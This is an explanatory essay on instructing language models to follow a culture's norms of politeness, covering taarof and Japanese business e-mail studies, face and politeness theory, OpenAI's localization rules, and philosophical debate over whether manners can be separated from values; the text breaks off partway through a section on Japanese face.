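# Steering language models toward a culture's norms of politeness, and whose norms count

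## What a cultural instruction is and how politeness is studied

A cultural instruction is text instructing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow the norms of a particular culture. It may name a country or language community, or it may spell out the norms themselves. A company might write one for a model it offers in many countries, and a user might write one to get help with a message to a colleague abroad. Much of the content of such instructions concerns manners, meaning how a response is worded, including its politeness, directness and forms of address. Substance is what the response contains, including its factual claims, recommendations and value judgements. People disagree about whether an instruction can change a model's manners without changing the substance, and about who should choose the manners.

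At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A model playing the passenger must either accept the free ride or insist on paying. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, point out that a non-Iranian might thank the driver warmly and assume the ride was free. Iranians would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying. Taarof is the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people refuse offers and override refusals before anyone accepts.

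A rule of always refusing would not work either. Of the 100 scenes that Gohari Sadr and colleagues first wrote for their test, 30% call for no ritual politeness (taarof). When an employee brings a traditional drink from her own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful. A model therefore has to work out from the place, the roles and the occasion which offers are ritual. The five models tested, GPT-4o and others of its generation, failed more than half the time when taarof was due.

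### System prompts and four ways of invoking a culture

A company usually puts a cultural instruction in the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation to guide the model's behavior. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so one sentence about Iran in the system prompt can affect every reply without changing the model itself. Users often never see the system prompt. They can also put their own cultural instruction in an ordinary message, which works the same way.

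There are four common ways to bring a culture in. The table applies each of them to the taxi ride, with invented wordings.

| Way of invoking the culture | What the model receives | Language of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Naming it | "This conversation takes place in Iran." | English |
| Stating its norms | "When a driver offers a free ride out of courtesy, decline and insist on paying." | English |
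| Assigning a native-speaker persona | "Answer in English as a native speaker of Persian." | English |
| Writing in its language | The whole scene in Persian, with no comment on customs | Persian |

A prompt that only names a culture leaves the model to supply the norms from its training. If the prompt states the norms, its author decides what they are, and may know the culture well or badly. In practice, people combine the two approaches. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to translate five workplace e-mails from American English into Japanese, using three prompts. The first only requested a translation. Another identified the sender as an American subordinate and the recipient as a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite tone. The longest added a paragraph on Japanese business etiquette, with instructions to address superiors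 by surname and job title, open and close with set phrases, and use honorifics (words or grammatical forms that mark people's relative standing).

The form of address changed at each step. Given only the request, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added a general honorific ending. When the prompt said the recipient was a Japanese supervisor, the model switched to the family name, and when given the paragraph on etiquette, it introduced the job title.

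Researchers often ask a model to adopt the persona of a native speaker instead of having it write in that speaker's language, because this spares them the translation. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether the persona is an adequate substitute. They gave eight models 600 questions about everyday interpersonal problems from an English-language forum. For each of twelve other languages, the model either answered the English question in English "as a native speaker", or received and answered the question in the language itself, after which the researchers translated the answer back. The two methods produced measurably different advice. Won and Hu note that they did not compare either set of answers with what actual speakers of the languages would recommend, so their results describe the models and not the communities. Anyone who reports that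 a model "becomes more Korean" under some instruction should at least specify which method they used.

### Speech acts and face

The driver's offer belongs to pragmatics, the study of how meaning and social effect depend on context beyond the literal words. A basic idea in the field is the speech act, which is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting, refusing, apologising or promising. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a review of research on misunderstanding, sets out three aspects of any utterance that the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle separated. The locutionary act is saying the words, the illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, and the perlocutionary effect is what the words bring about in the listener. The passenger who thanks the driver and walks off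 has understood every word but mistaken the illocutionary act, taking a ritual courtesy for a gift.

Linguists call errors of this kind pragmatic failure. They are common between speech communities because conventions for requesting, refusing and warning differ. In an example from Tenzer and colleagues, someone asks whether a report will be ready by five o'clock, and a Japanese coworker replies that it is possible. The coworker may mean to signal hesitation, but an accurate word-for-word translation leaves an American reader expecting the report by five.

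Politeness researchers explain much of this behaviour through face, the public self-image that people in a conversation try to protect for themselves and each other. They took the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) sets out the most influential theory based on face. Brown and Levinson studied three unrelated languages (Tamil in south India, Tzeltal among Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, and English in Britain and the United States) and concluded that polite behaviour follows common principles despite its visible variety.

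Brown and Levinson's theory divides face into two wants. Positive face is the want to have other people's approval, and negative face is the want to act without interference. ("Positive" and "negative" don't imply praise or blame here.) Many ordinary speech acts put one of these wants at risk, and the theory calls them face-threatening acts. A request threatens the listener's negative face because it presses the listener to do something. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face. Speakers can also threaten their own face, for instance by admitting a mistake in an apology.

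A speaker who has such an act in mind can choose among five strategies. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates them with a pile of dirty dishes. From the most to the least threatening, they are:

- Make the request baldly: "Wash the dishes."
- Use positive politeness, which stresses solidarity with the listener: "How about washing the dishes for us?"
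- Use negative politeness, which stresses the listener's freedom to decline: "Could you do the dishes?"
- Go off record and hint: "I wonder if we have any clean dishes."
- Leave the request unmade.

Negative politeness ranks as safer than positive politeness because a speaker who shows solidarity assumes a closeness that the listener may not feel. Hinting ranks as safer still because the speaker can deny having asked for anything, but the listener may miss the hint.

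### The weight of an act

How does a speaker settle on one of the five? In Brown and Levinson's account the choice depends on how heavy the threat is, and the weight is a sum of three quantities:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

S is the speaker and H is the hearer. D is the social distance between them, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the rank of the imposition, or how much this kind of act imposes on people in the culture concerned. As W rises, speakers move down the list from bald requests toward hints and silence.

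Others have supplied the scale that Brown and Levinson did not. In *Improvising Linguistic Style*, Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997) used the formula to let computer characters improvise their own phrasing. Each quantity ran from 0 to 50, so W ran from 0 to 150. Totals up to 50 gave a direct request, 51 to 80 positive politeness, 81 to 120 negative politeness, and anything higher a hint. They tried it on a scene from *Casablanca* in which a customer orders two drinks. Requests for action had an R of 45. If the waiter is an old friend, with D at 4 and P at 0, the total is 49 and the customer orders directly. If distance or power is much larger, the program could produce "You wouldn't want to bring us two cointreaux would you?"

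The same scale applies to an employee who owes a boss a report and a friend a draft, and needs two more days to finish each. The numbers and wordings in the table are invented, but the cut-off points come from Walker and colleagues.

| Listener | D | P | R | W | Strategy | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 | Bald request | "I need two more days." |
| Boss | 25 | 40 | 30 | 95 | Negative politeness | "Would it be possible to have two more days?" |
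| Boss, in a culture where rank counts for little | 10 | 15 | 30 | 55 | Positive politeness | "We're nearly there, so shall we say Thursday?" |
| Boss, in a culture where rank and deadlines count for a great deal | 30 | 48 | 45 | 123 | Hint | "Some of the figures have not come in yet." |

The friend and the first boss face the same imposition, a two-day delay, so the difference between them comes entirely from distance and power. The employee, the report and the delay are the same for all three bosses, so only culture changes the numbers. It determines how distant an employee and a manager are, how much a manager's authority matters in conversation, and how serious it is to ask for more time.

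Culture also affects how the speaker words the chosen strategy. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, review research that found both effects within English. British students who e-mail their lecturers show deference to mark the difference in power, while Australian students treat lecturers as social peers and emphasise closeness, which amounts to a lower P or D for the same pair of roles. British speakers also use "please" as a routine marker of politeness, whereas Americans often avoid it, particularly where one person has power over the other. A British and an American speaker who arrived at the same W might therefore phrase the request differently, and an instruction to "be polite in English" leaves open how much deference to show and whether to say "please".

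Brown and Levinson offered the sum only as an approximation, and Walker and colleagues chose their values for illustration, warning that the real ones would need to be measured for each culture. Adding the terms also hides how much each contributed to the total. A complete stranger without authority and a familiar superior can yield the same W, though few people would address them alike. Some scholars of Japanese reject the theory's claim to be universal, because Japanese speakers must choose an honorific form even for a sentence that threatens nobody.

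The formula is useful for describing what a cultural instruction requires of a language model, though the model doesn't need to compute the sum either. If an instruction only names Japan, the model has to estimate distance, power and imposition as Japanese colleagues would, and then find the right forms. The etiquette paragraph in Tenzer and colleagues' longest prompt provides part of this by stating that people of lower status apologise more when they impose on superiors, which describes how P should affect the wording.

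### Three questions about separating manners from substance

*Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024) describes the usual account of how people speak. A speaker starts with a goal, picks a speech act that serves it, and then chooses a strategy that fits norms the speaker and listener both know. The employee's goal is to get two more days, and culture shapes how the employee asks for them without changing that goal. If language models worked the same way, a company could change the strategy and be confident that the goal would stay the same.

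Whether changing a model's manners also changes the substance of what it says is a causal question. Tenzer and colleagues distinguish agreement with a culture's values from skill with its language patterns. A model might endorse steep hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt e-mail to a supervisor. This does not settle the causal question, because a model that is poor at matching manners to values could still shift its advice whenever someone adjusts its tone.

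An example from Won and Hu gives some reason for concern. They asked GPT-5.5 how to respond to a boyfriend who meets all feedback with "I didn't mean to". When the model wrote in Korean, it suggested a reply that explained the effect of his actions and expressed hope that he would not hear it as an attack. When it wrote in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Asked separately to choose a type of action, the model picked redirection, a less confrontational approach, in the Korean condition and confrontation in the persona condition. The tone and the recommendation changed together, but the example cannot show that the tone drove the advice. The researchers did not ask for a firmer tone. They switched between the Korean language and a Korean persona in English, which could have altered both the tone and the advice. A cleaner test would change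 only the manners and then check whether the recommendation changed.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change affects only the politeness of a message or also its substance. One of Tenzer and colleagues' e-mails asks a boss for a two-day extension because a dashboard is out of date. When the prompt included the paragraph on etiquette, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may read this as customary humility before a request. Taken literally, it is an admission of fault for the delay that the American sender never made. Politeness and substance also overlap in the last option on the theory's list, where a speaker judges the threat too great and never makes the request, so that politeness removes the substance altogether.

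Experiments on a model cannot by themselves settle whether anyone can state a rule of manners without endorsing a value. "Address superiors by surname and job title" reads like a convention that a person could follow without caring about rank, much as an atheist can remove his shoes at a temple. But the same paragraph of the Japanese prompt also attributes Japan's often indirect communication to collectivism and high power distance, meaning that people accept large differences of rank. The prompt therefore describes what people supposedly value as well as what they do. A writer can describe a value without approving of it, so even this description need not endorse hierarchy. Still, a model that follows the rule will treat managers and juniors differently in every message it writes, and a critic may think that doing so consistently upholds the ranking, whatever the prompt's writer believes.

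*Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, suggests that choosing whose manners to follow is itself a value choice. Nearly everyone agrees that speakers should be honest, relevant and considerate, but cultures differ on how to put this into practice. A plain imperative is an acceptable request in some settings and needs rewording as a question in others, and a short answer that seems rude to one group would strike another as a relief from overbearing talk. The column concludes that training a model to speak in a particular voice cannot be neutral between values. It discusses only training, but the point also applies to prompts, since an instruction to follow one group's conventions sets another group's aside. Leaving the instruction out does not avoid the choice, because the model then falls back on whatever manners its training favoured.

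One can answer yes to this last question whatever one thinks about the other two. Even if experiments found that a change of tone never altered a model's advice, and everyone accepted that a rule about titles is mere convention, a company installing a writing assistant in a Seoul office would still have to choose between the deferential forms that senior managers may expect and the flatter ones that some younger staff may prefer. Either choice would give some people in the office a tool that uses the forms they think proper and leave others with one that doesn't. Someone who holds that manners and values are inseparable will consider the choice weightier, because choosing the forms of address would also mean choosing the advice and the view of rank that come with them.

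## The view that manners can be adapted while values stay fixed

Some people hold that a model can adopt a culture's politeness, directness and forms of address while its facts, advice and moral commitments stay the same everywhere. The clearest institutional statement of this view is OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which explains how the company intends to localize ChatGPT, or adapt it to particular countries. Under the policy, a localized ChatGPT may use another language or tone, but the facts it gives, and the balance among them, must stay the same.

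The mention of balance matters because an answer can include every relevant fact and still mislead by emphasizing some over others. When local law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the policy requires each response to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds. The policy does allow some content to vary. In Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a version for students that incorporates the local curriculum, which affects the topics they study. A defender would say that two students who ask the same factual question should still get the same facts.

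The promise covers facts but is less clear about values. The same policy says that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values" to be locally relevant, which sounds like more than a change of tone. OpenAI addresses the treatment of values in its longer rulebook.

### The localization clause

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI says that localization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. Guidelines are the weakest of the document's rules, and context alone can override them. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even if no one mentions it.

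OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places tone and style at this weakest level, while truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. If a user writes to ChatGPT in very formal Japanese, the model may reply just as formally without being asked, but it must not take the formality as a sign that the user wants a more flattering account of Japanese history.

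The objectivity principle also limits how much has to stay fixed. On a question of fact, the model should give the best-supported answer. On a disputed moral question such as euthanasia, it should normally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. ChatGPT is therefore meant to keep much less than a complete moral outlook fixed across countries. This makes the view easier to defend, because users in Japan and Brazil don't have to accept OpenAI's opinion on euthanasia. Neutrality is still a moral choice, as OpenAI concedes in noting that some people will object to a model that stays neutral on things they consider wrong.

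One of the Spec's examples shows that respect and substance can be hard to separate. A user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. The approved answer describes a council of elders that many communities trust, and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The rejected answer adds that modern courts should probably replace jirgas, which OpenAI calls judgmental and disrespectful. The more respectful answer therefore also leaves out a recommendation. A defender of the view can reply that the recommendation didn't belong in the answer for any audience, so respect for Afghans was not the reason for leaving it out.

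The clause applies to OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow it but doesn't require them to, and the Spec approves of a model arguing against affirmative action when a developer tells it to. A company that writes its own cultural instruction can therefore change the model's expressed values as well as its manners, if it does so explicitly and within the Spec's firm limits.

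OpenAI has since revised the document. The company's *Model Release Notes* list an update in August 2026, and on 29 October it published a reorganized version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance and let style adapt to people's preferences. It also added a default on following relevant social norms. Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. The localization clause was one of these in the 2025 version, so it appears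 to remain in the new one.

The revision moves OpenAI further toward the view that manners can vary while substance stays fixed, and it prompted a dispute about where the line between them lies. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut back sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and that it described these cuts as removing style guidance. He argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Anyone who wants to adapt only a model's manners has to be able to say which rules are manners.

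### Moral rules and conventions

Developmental psychologists have a test for telling manners from values. Elliot Turiel's *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes moral rules, which concern people's welfare, rights and fair treatment, from conventions, which coordinate life within a group. Hitting a classmate breaks a moral rule, while calling a teacher by her first name at a school that expects a title breaks a convention.

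In the test, an interviewer describes someone breaking a rule, then asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or in another country where people have no such rule. People who answer yes are treating the rule as a convention, and those who answer no are treating it as moral. The interviewer also asks for reasons, since people tend to justify moral judgements by citing harm or unfairness, and conventional ones by citing rules and expectations. Turiel describes a five-year-old who said that a school could allow children to go without clothes but could not make hitting all right, because hitting hurts people.

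In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Judith Smetana found the same pattern in children aged about two and a half to five. Even devout children separate the two kinds of rule. In *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality* (1993), Larry Nucci and Turiel asked them what would follow if God had made different rules. Most thought that a different day of worship would then be fine, but that stealing would still be wrong even if God commanded it.

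In *Korean Children's Conceptions of Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Song, Smetana and Kim (1987) found that Korean children also distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The Korean children explained conventions by status, social roles and courtesy more often than American children did. A child can thus take rank and courtesy seriously and still think the rules that express them can be changed.

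The table applies the test to three hypothetical instructions from a company to a writing assistant. The answers are the ones we would expect from Turiel's theory.

| Instruction | Acceptable to ignore if the director allowed it? | Acceptable to ignore in a country without the rule? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address the director by title | Yes | Yes | Convention |
| Do not tell clients that a faulty product is safe | No | No | Moral |
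| Never contradict the director in front of a client | Yes | Yes | Convention, but following it is wrong if silence would put the client at risk |

The rule about contradiction is a convention for protecting face, and following it does no harm in most meetings. But if the director tells a client that a faulty product is safe, following the rule leaves the client in danger. Someone who accepts Turiel's distinction can say that the assistant should follow the custom until it conflicts with the client's welfare, and then look for a courteous way to correct the director, with the custom still governing the wording.

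### Groups that treat customs as moral

The test would be less useful to a company working across countries if people in many of those countries treated customs as moral rules. In *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller reported finding such people in India. They wrote 39 short cases of behaviour and presented them to 180 children and 60 adults in Hyde Park, Chicago. In the temple town of Bhubaneswar, they interviewed a matching number of Brahmans (members of a high Hindu caste) and 120 people from castes then called untouchable.

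The Indian respondents considered many of the acts that the Americans accepted to be wrong. Examples included a widow eating fish two or three times a week, an eldest son having his hair cut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, and a 25-year-old son addressing his father by his first name. Brahmans generally did not regard the rules against such acts as local customs that people could change by agreement. Shweder and colleagues concluded that the division between morality and convention is a product of particular cultures.

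In the same volume, Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in *Morality: Its Structure, Functions, and Vagaries* (1987) that the two groups held different beliefs about what the acts do. Many people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual desire and that she would offend her dead husband's spirit, and that the son's haircut and meal could harm his father's soul. An American who shared these beliefs might well condemn the same acts because they hurt someone. On this account, the groups disagree about facts concerning an unseen world, but both object to harm.

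That reply is convincing for the widow and the mourning son, but it doesn't obviously cover the son who uses his father's first name, the case closest to a cultural instruction. Here a defender needs to argue instead that convention determines which words insult a father, and that a son who knowingly uses those words is being unkind. Chicago and Bhubaneswar could then share a moral rule against humiliating one's father while differing on what humiliates him. A model that used the respectful form in each place would be applying one value through two conventions. This argument works if people in Bhubaneswar object to the first name because it insults the father. But someone who believes that a son owes his father deference even when the father doesn't mind has a different value, and the argument doesn't account for that difference.

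Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias designed their study, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), to address the reply about harm. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. The sample had 12 groups of 30, divided by city, age (adults or children) and social class. The researchers wrote stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a woman cutting up an old national flag to clean her toilet, and a family eating its dog after a car killed it. They asked whether anyone was harmed, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be acceptable in a country where it was common.

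Students at elite universities mostly saw the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, saw them as moral matters, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgements better than their beliefs about harm did. Judgements varied by social class as well as nationality, which is a reason to doubt that one instruction can suit a whole country.

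Defenders have questioned whether participants believed that the acts were harmless. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman examined a similar story, about a brother and sister who have sex once in secret with no ill effects. Many of their participants doubted that the act was free of any risk of harm. If Haidt's participants had similar doubts, some of their condemnation may have rested on harm. But Haidt, Koller and Dias had asked about harm, and the differences between groups remained after they allowed for the answers, so the objection weakens their result but does not refute it.

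Table manners can produce the same effect among Americans. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), Shaun Nichols described a dinner guest who snorts and then spits into his water glass before drinking from it. He asked people to judge disgusting breaches like this one, ordinary breaches of manners, and standard moral wrongs such as hitting. They rated the disgusting breaches as more serious than the ordinary ones and were less willing to say that the host's permission would make them all right. A rule of etiquette therefore looked moral on Turiel's test. Nichols proposed that rules gain this status when breaking them provokes a strong emotion.

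A defender can answer that even with the host's permission, the other guests still have to watch. Also, few of the rules in a cultural instruction concern disgust. Using a surname, adding an honorific or hinting at a request does not disgust anyone. Nichols's mechanism could still extend to these rules, because a junior employee who uses an overly familiar form may provoke real anger, which is also a strong emotion.

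These studies are strong evidence that people don't all draw the line between manners and values in the same place. They are weaker evidence against adapting a model's manners, because a model that uses the respectful form in Bhubaneswar satisfies users whether they consider it a duty or a custom. The findings are a bigger problem when a company dismisses a rule as mere style. If it let its assistant address everyone by first name, some users would see this as a harmless preference, while others would think it was morally wrong.

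### Following etiquette without endorsing it

Turiel studied how people classify rules. Philosophers have asked what a rule of etiquette requires of someone who doesn't care about it. Philippa Foot gave an influential answer in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), which starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative depends on what a person wants, as in "If you want to catch the noon train, you should leave now." A categorical imperative applies whatever the person wants. Kant and many later philosophers held that moral requirements are categorical and that this gives them a special authority over us.

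Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette also apply whatever a person wants. For example, a written invitation in the third person requires a reply in the third person. Someone who thinks this is silly still breaks the rule by answering "I'd love to come". Yet few people would say he has a reason to comply if he doesn't care about etiquette and nothing else depends on it. So a rule can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to obey it. Foot then argued that the same holds for morality. Someone who rejects morality may be wicked, but nobody has shown that he must be irrational.

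The part about etiquette supports the view that manners can be separated from values. If what counts as correct etiquette doesn't depend on anyone's commitment to the rules, an outsider can learn and follow them without adopting the outlook behind them. An egalitarian, for example, can write a properly deferential letter in Japanese. A language model could do the same, whether or not it makes sense to say that a model is committed to anything.

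Foot's conclusion about morality is less helpful to this view. She argued that moral rules and rules of etiquette have the same logical form, since both bind people regardless of their wishes. A company therefore cannot use that feature to separate values from manners. The difference must lie in what the rules are about, such as welfare and rights, which leads back to the disputes over Turiel's test. Her argument also shows that someone could follow moral rules as an outsider follows etiquette. If a model can produce a culture's courtesies without commitment, it could produce that culture's moral judgements in the same way, and a cultural instruction might trigger both. Foot later abandoned the 1972 position. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that moral considerations do give people reasons to act whatever they want, which restores a difference between morality and etiquette.

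### The translator

Translators routinely change manners while keeping the message, which shows that people can often separate the two. To translate "You need to sign this by Friday" into French, a translator has to choose between *tu*, the familiar word for "you", and *vous*, the formal one, although the English doesn't indicate which. A translator working into Japanese may have to add an honorific and soften the demand. The translation succeeds if the reader still learns that a signature is required by Friday, and a bilingual colleague can check this by comparing the texts.

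A translation can keep the message without keeping the literal content. Eugene Nida, in *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964), described a kind of translation that aims to give its readers much the same relation to the message as the original readers had. GPT-4.5 added the Japanese phrase for "my failure to check properly" to a request. By Nida's standard, the phrase is acceptable if the supervisor, as a competent reader, takes it to mean no more than "sorry to bother you".

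The comparison with translation works best when a model rewrites an existing text, because the text provides a fixed message to preserve. When a user asks whether to confront a manager, there is no such text, and the model produces the advice and its tone together. A developer can make the task more like translation by having the model draft its advice under neutral instructions and then reword it for the culture in a separate step. The developer can then compare the two versions, though the neutral draft will still reflect assumptions from the model's training.

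### What the view needs to be true of models

Manners and substance are separable in principle, but whether a particular model separates them depends on how it learned to write. The human text a model is trained on probably pairs deferential wording with advice to defer, and blunt wording with advice to stand one's ground. Instructing the model to be deferential might therefore also make it more likely to advise deference. A human translator can notice and correct such a shift in the advice, but a defender of the view needs evidence that models avoid it too.

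The requirement can be stated precisely. Let q be a question, A the action that the model recommends, and m₁ and m₂ two sets of manners, such as direct and deferential. The view requires that, for each question,

P(A | q, m₁) ≈ P(A | q, m₂)

The model should be about as likely to recommend each action under either set of manners. The comparison uses probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a user asks whether to report a manager's false expense claim, and researchers run the question 100 times under each instruction. If the model recommends reporting 80 times when direct and 78 times when deferential, the difference could easily be chance, but 80 and 55 would mean that the manners had changed the advice. Researchers also need to compare the results question by question, since an average over many questions could hide shifts in opposite directions.

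Giving the same recommendation would not be enough if readers understood it differently. "This dose is above the safe limit" and "some doctors might prefer a slightly lower dose" both point toward taking less, but a patient could miss the danger in the gentler version. OpenAI's promise to preserve the balance of facts would be of little use to that patient. In a full test, members of the culture would read the answers and report what they would do.

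The view also depends on the wording of the instruction. If a prompt says only "Respond as a Japanese colleague would", a model that changed its advice could be following the instruction correctly. Defenders of the view can fairly ask critics to test narrower instructions, such as "Use surnames and titles", but the results may not apply to prompts that only name a country.

OpenAI's documents cannot supply this evidence, since they describe the behaviour the company is aiming for. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A change of tone could therefore alter a model's advice even though OpenAI's rules forbid it.

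## The view that manners express values

Some people want to adapt a model's manners while keeping its values fixed. Their main opponents hold that the way a model addresses someone already expresses a judgement about what that person is owed, so a change of manners can change a value. A finding that a model recommends the same actions whether its manners are direct or deferential would therefore satisfy the first group but not these opponents. Some of them argue from the nature of respect, and others from languages in which speakers mark social relations in almost every sentence.

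### Courtesy as acknowledgement

Many philosophers assume that we have done our duty to other people if we leave them free to pursue their own aims. Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argues that we also owe them courtesy. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every person has dignity, a worth that does not depend on rank or achievement, and morality requires us to acknowledge it.
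2. We acknowledge it indirectly when we adjust our plans to other people's interests, but we must also acknowledge it directly, by showing people that we think they deserve this.
3. Only polite behaviour acknowledges dignity directly.
4. Treating people politely is therefore part of treating them with respect, and rudeness is a moral failing even when it does not get in anyone's way.

The third premise looks too strong, because we could just tell people that they are worthy of respect. Buss answers that a diner who said "Pass the salt, you are worthy of respect" would only be using an odd substitute for "please". She counts anything that serves the purpose of courtesy as a form of courtesy. This makes the premise true almost by definition, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise.

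To support this premise, Buss imagines a community in which everyone obeys Kant's moral law and trusts the others to do so. One member could still study her fingernails whenever a neighbour tried to talk to her. She would not obstruct any of his plans, but she would imply that his concerns don't matter. Buss also compares dignity with expertise. A researcher who reads an expert's papers relies on her knowledge, but he fails to acknowledge it properly if he interrupts her explanations and rolls his eyes. Buss admits that such examples cannot prove the premise. A critic could agree that both people behave badly but say they are unkind, without accepting that they deny anyone's dignity.

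If Buss is right, Philippa Foot was wrong to suggest that a person who doesn't care about etiquette may have no reason to follow it. Buss accepts that the rules differ from group to group. But she thinks that once we know an act would be rude in its setting, the duty to avoid it is no more optional than the duty to keep a promise. Other duties can still outweigh it, as when we have to be rude to someone to save his life.

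### Civility as a common language

Cheshire Calhoun's *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) gives convention a larger role. In one of her examples, cited in Love's *Civility* (2017), a man walks carefully around his neighbour's lawn while sarcastically promising not to step on the "precious grass". He respects the neighbour's wishes but is still uncivil. Calhoun concludes that civility means displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness. A display succeeds only if the other person can recognise it, and people recognise it because their society has agreed on what counts as respectful. Anyone who wants to communicate respect therefore has to use the society's current signs, including some they would not have chosen.

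Calhoun's account is easier than Buss's to apply to a language model. For Buss, treating people with respect means acknowledging their dignity because they have it. A model may be unable to do this, although the company that sets its manners can. Calhoun holds that an action can display disrespect whatever the person behind it intended, because its meaning is social. On this view, a model's reply can show contempt for a user even if neither the model nor anyone else meant it.

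Calhoun also thinks that social consensus determines which views deserve a civil response. People owe civility to those on the other side of a question while their society still disputes it, but not to those who hold a view that the society has agreed is intolerable. A user who defended atheism might therefore get a courteous hearing under one country's norms of civility and a rebuke under another's. An instruction to follow local norms, even if it was meant to change only a model's tone, would then also affect which opinions the model treated as open to discussion.

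Love objects that Calhoun's account gives too much authority to whatever a society happens to approve. He imagines Mina, who lives under a dictator in a country where guests must offer a blessing in his name when they enter a house. Her family died in one of his purges. When her neighbours invite her to dinner, she bows and thanks them instead. By Calhoun's standard, Mina has failed to show respect. Love thinks she should be able to explain herself and agree with her hosts on another sign of respect. Norlock, reviewing Calhoun's essay collection *Moral Aims*, notes that Calhoun accepts civility can conflict with integrity. A company in that country whose prompt said "Greet users as people here greet each other" would face Mina's problem, since the custom would require the model to praise the ruler.

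### Confucian ritual propriety

Amy Olberding's *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019) defends politeness with the help of early Confucian philosophers. Their central term is *li*, usually translated as "ritual" or "ritual propriety". Olberding's *It's Not Them, It's You* (2015) explains that li governed funerals and conduct at court, but also greetings, meals and the receipt of gifts. Modern writers on politeness often distinguish etiquette, a group's local rules, from manners, the widely shared values behind those rules. Li includes both. A company that wants a culture's etiquette without its values relies on a distinction that the Confucians did not build into li.

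Olberding argues that Western philosophers came to see manners as trivial for historical reasons. Cicero, Hume and Kant all took an interest in them. In the eighteenth century, Lord Chesterfield's published letters to his son made politeness look like a technique for social climbing, and Rousseau complained that it hid people's real characters. Publishers later sold newly prosperous families etiquette manuals that contained much advice on formal rules and little on virtue. This history suggests that readers should be wary of treating the separation of manners from morals as obvious, though it doesn't show that the two belong together.

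Lambert (2020), in a review of *The Wrong of Rudeness*, contrasts Olberding's account of the value li expresses with a liberal one. Liberals value civility because it allows people with different aims to live as they choose, while Olberding's Confucians value it because it sustains the relationships that make up much of a good life. In her account, people depend on one another far more than they notice, and their moods are often unfriendly, so they need training in habits that fit this dependence. She draws the point about training from the philosopher Xunzi.

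Lambert wonders whether a liberal could accept the need for courtesy and still deny that social bonds are the highest good. He suggests that Paul Gauguin, for example, may have produced valuable art only because he neglected such bonds. If a liberal can hold both views, a Confucian and a liberal could write the same letter of thanks for different reasons. A reader could tell from the letter's form that its writer valued courtesy, but not why. By the same reasoning, a model could use polite forms that Confucians recommend without advising anyone to put family before personal ambition.

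### The linguists' objection

Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988) that Brown and Levinson's negative face, the want to act without interference, reflects a Western picture of people as independent individuals. In her view, Japanese speakers care less about protecting a private territory than about their position in a group and their acceptance by its members. One of her examples is *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a polite phrase used on first meeting, even though it imposes on a stranger by literally asking them to treat the speaker favourably. Pizziconi summarises Matsumoto's argument in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* and then criticises it.

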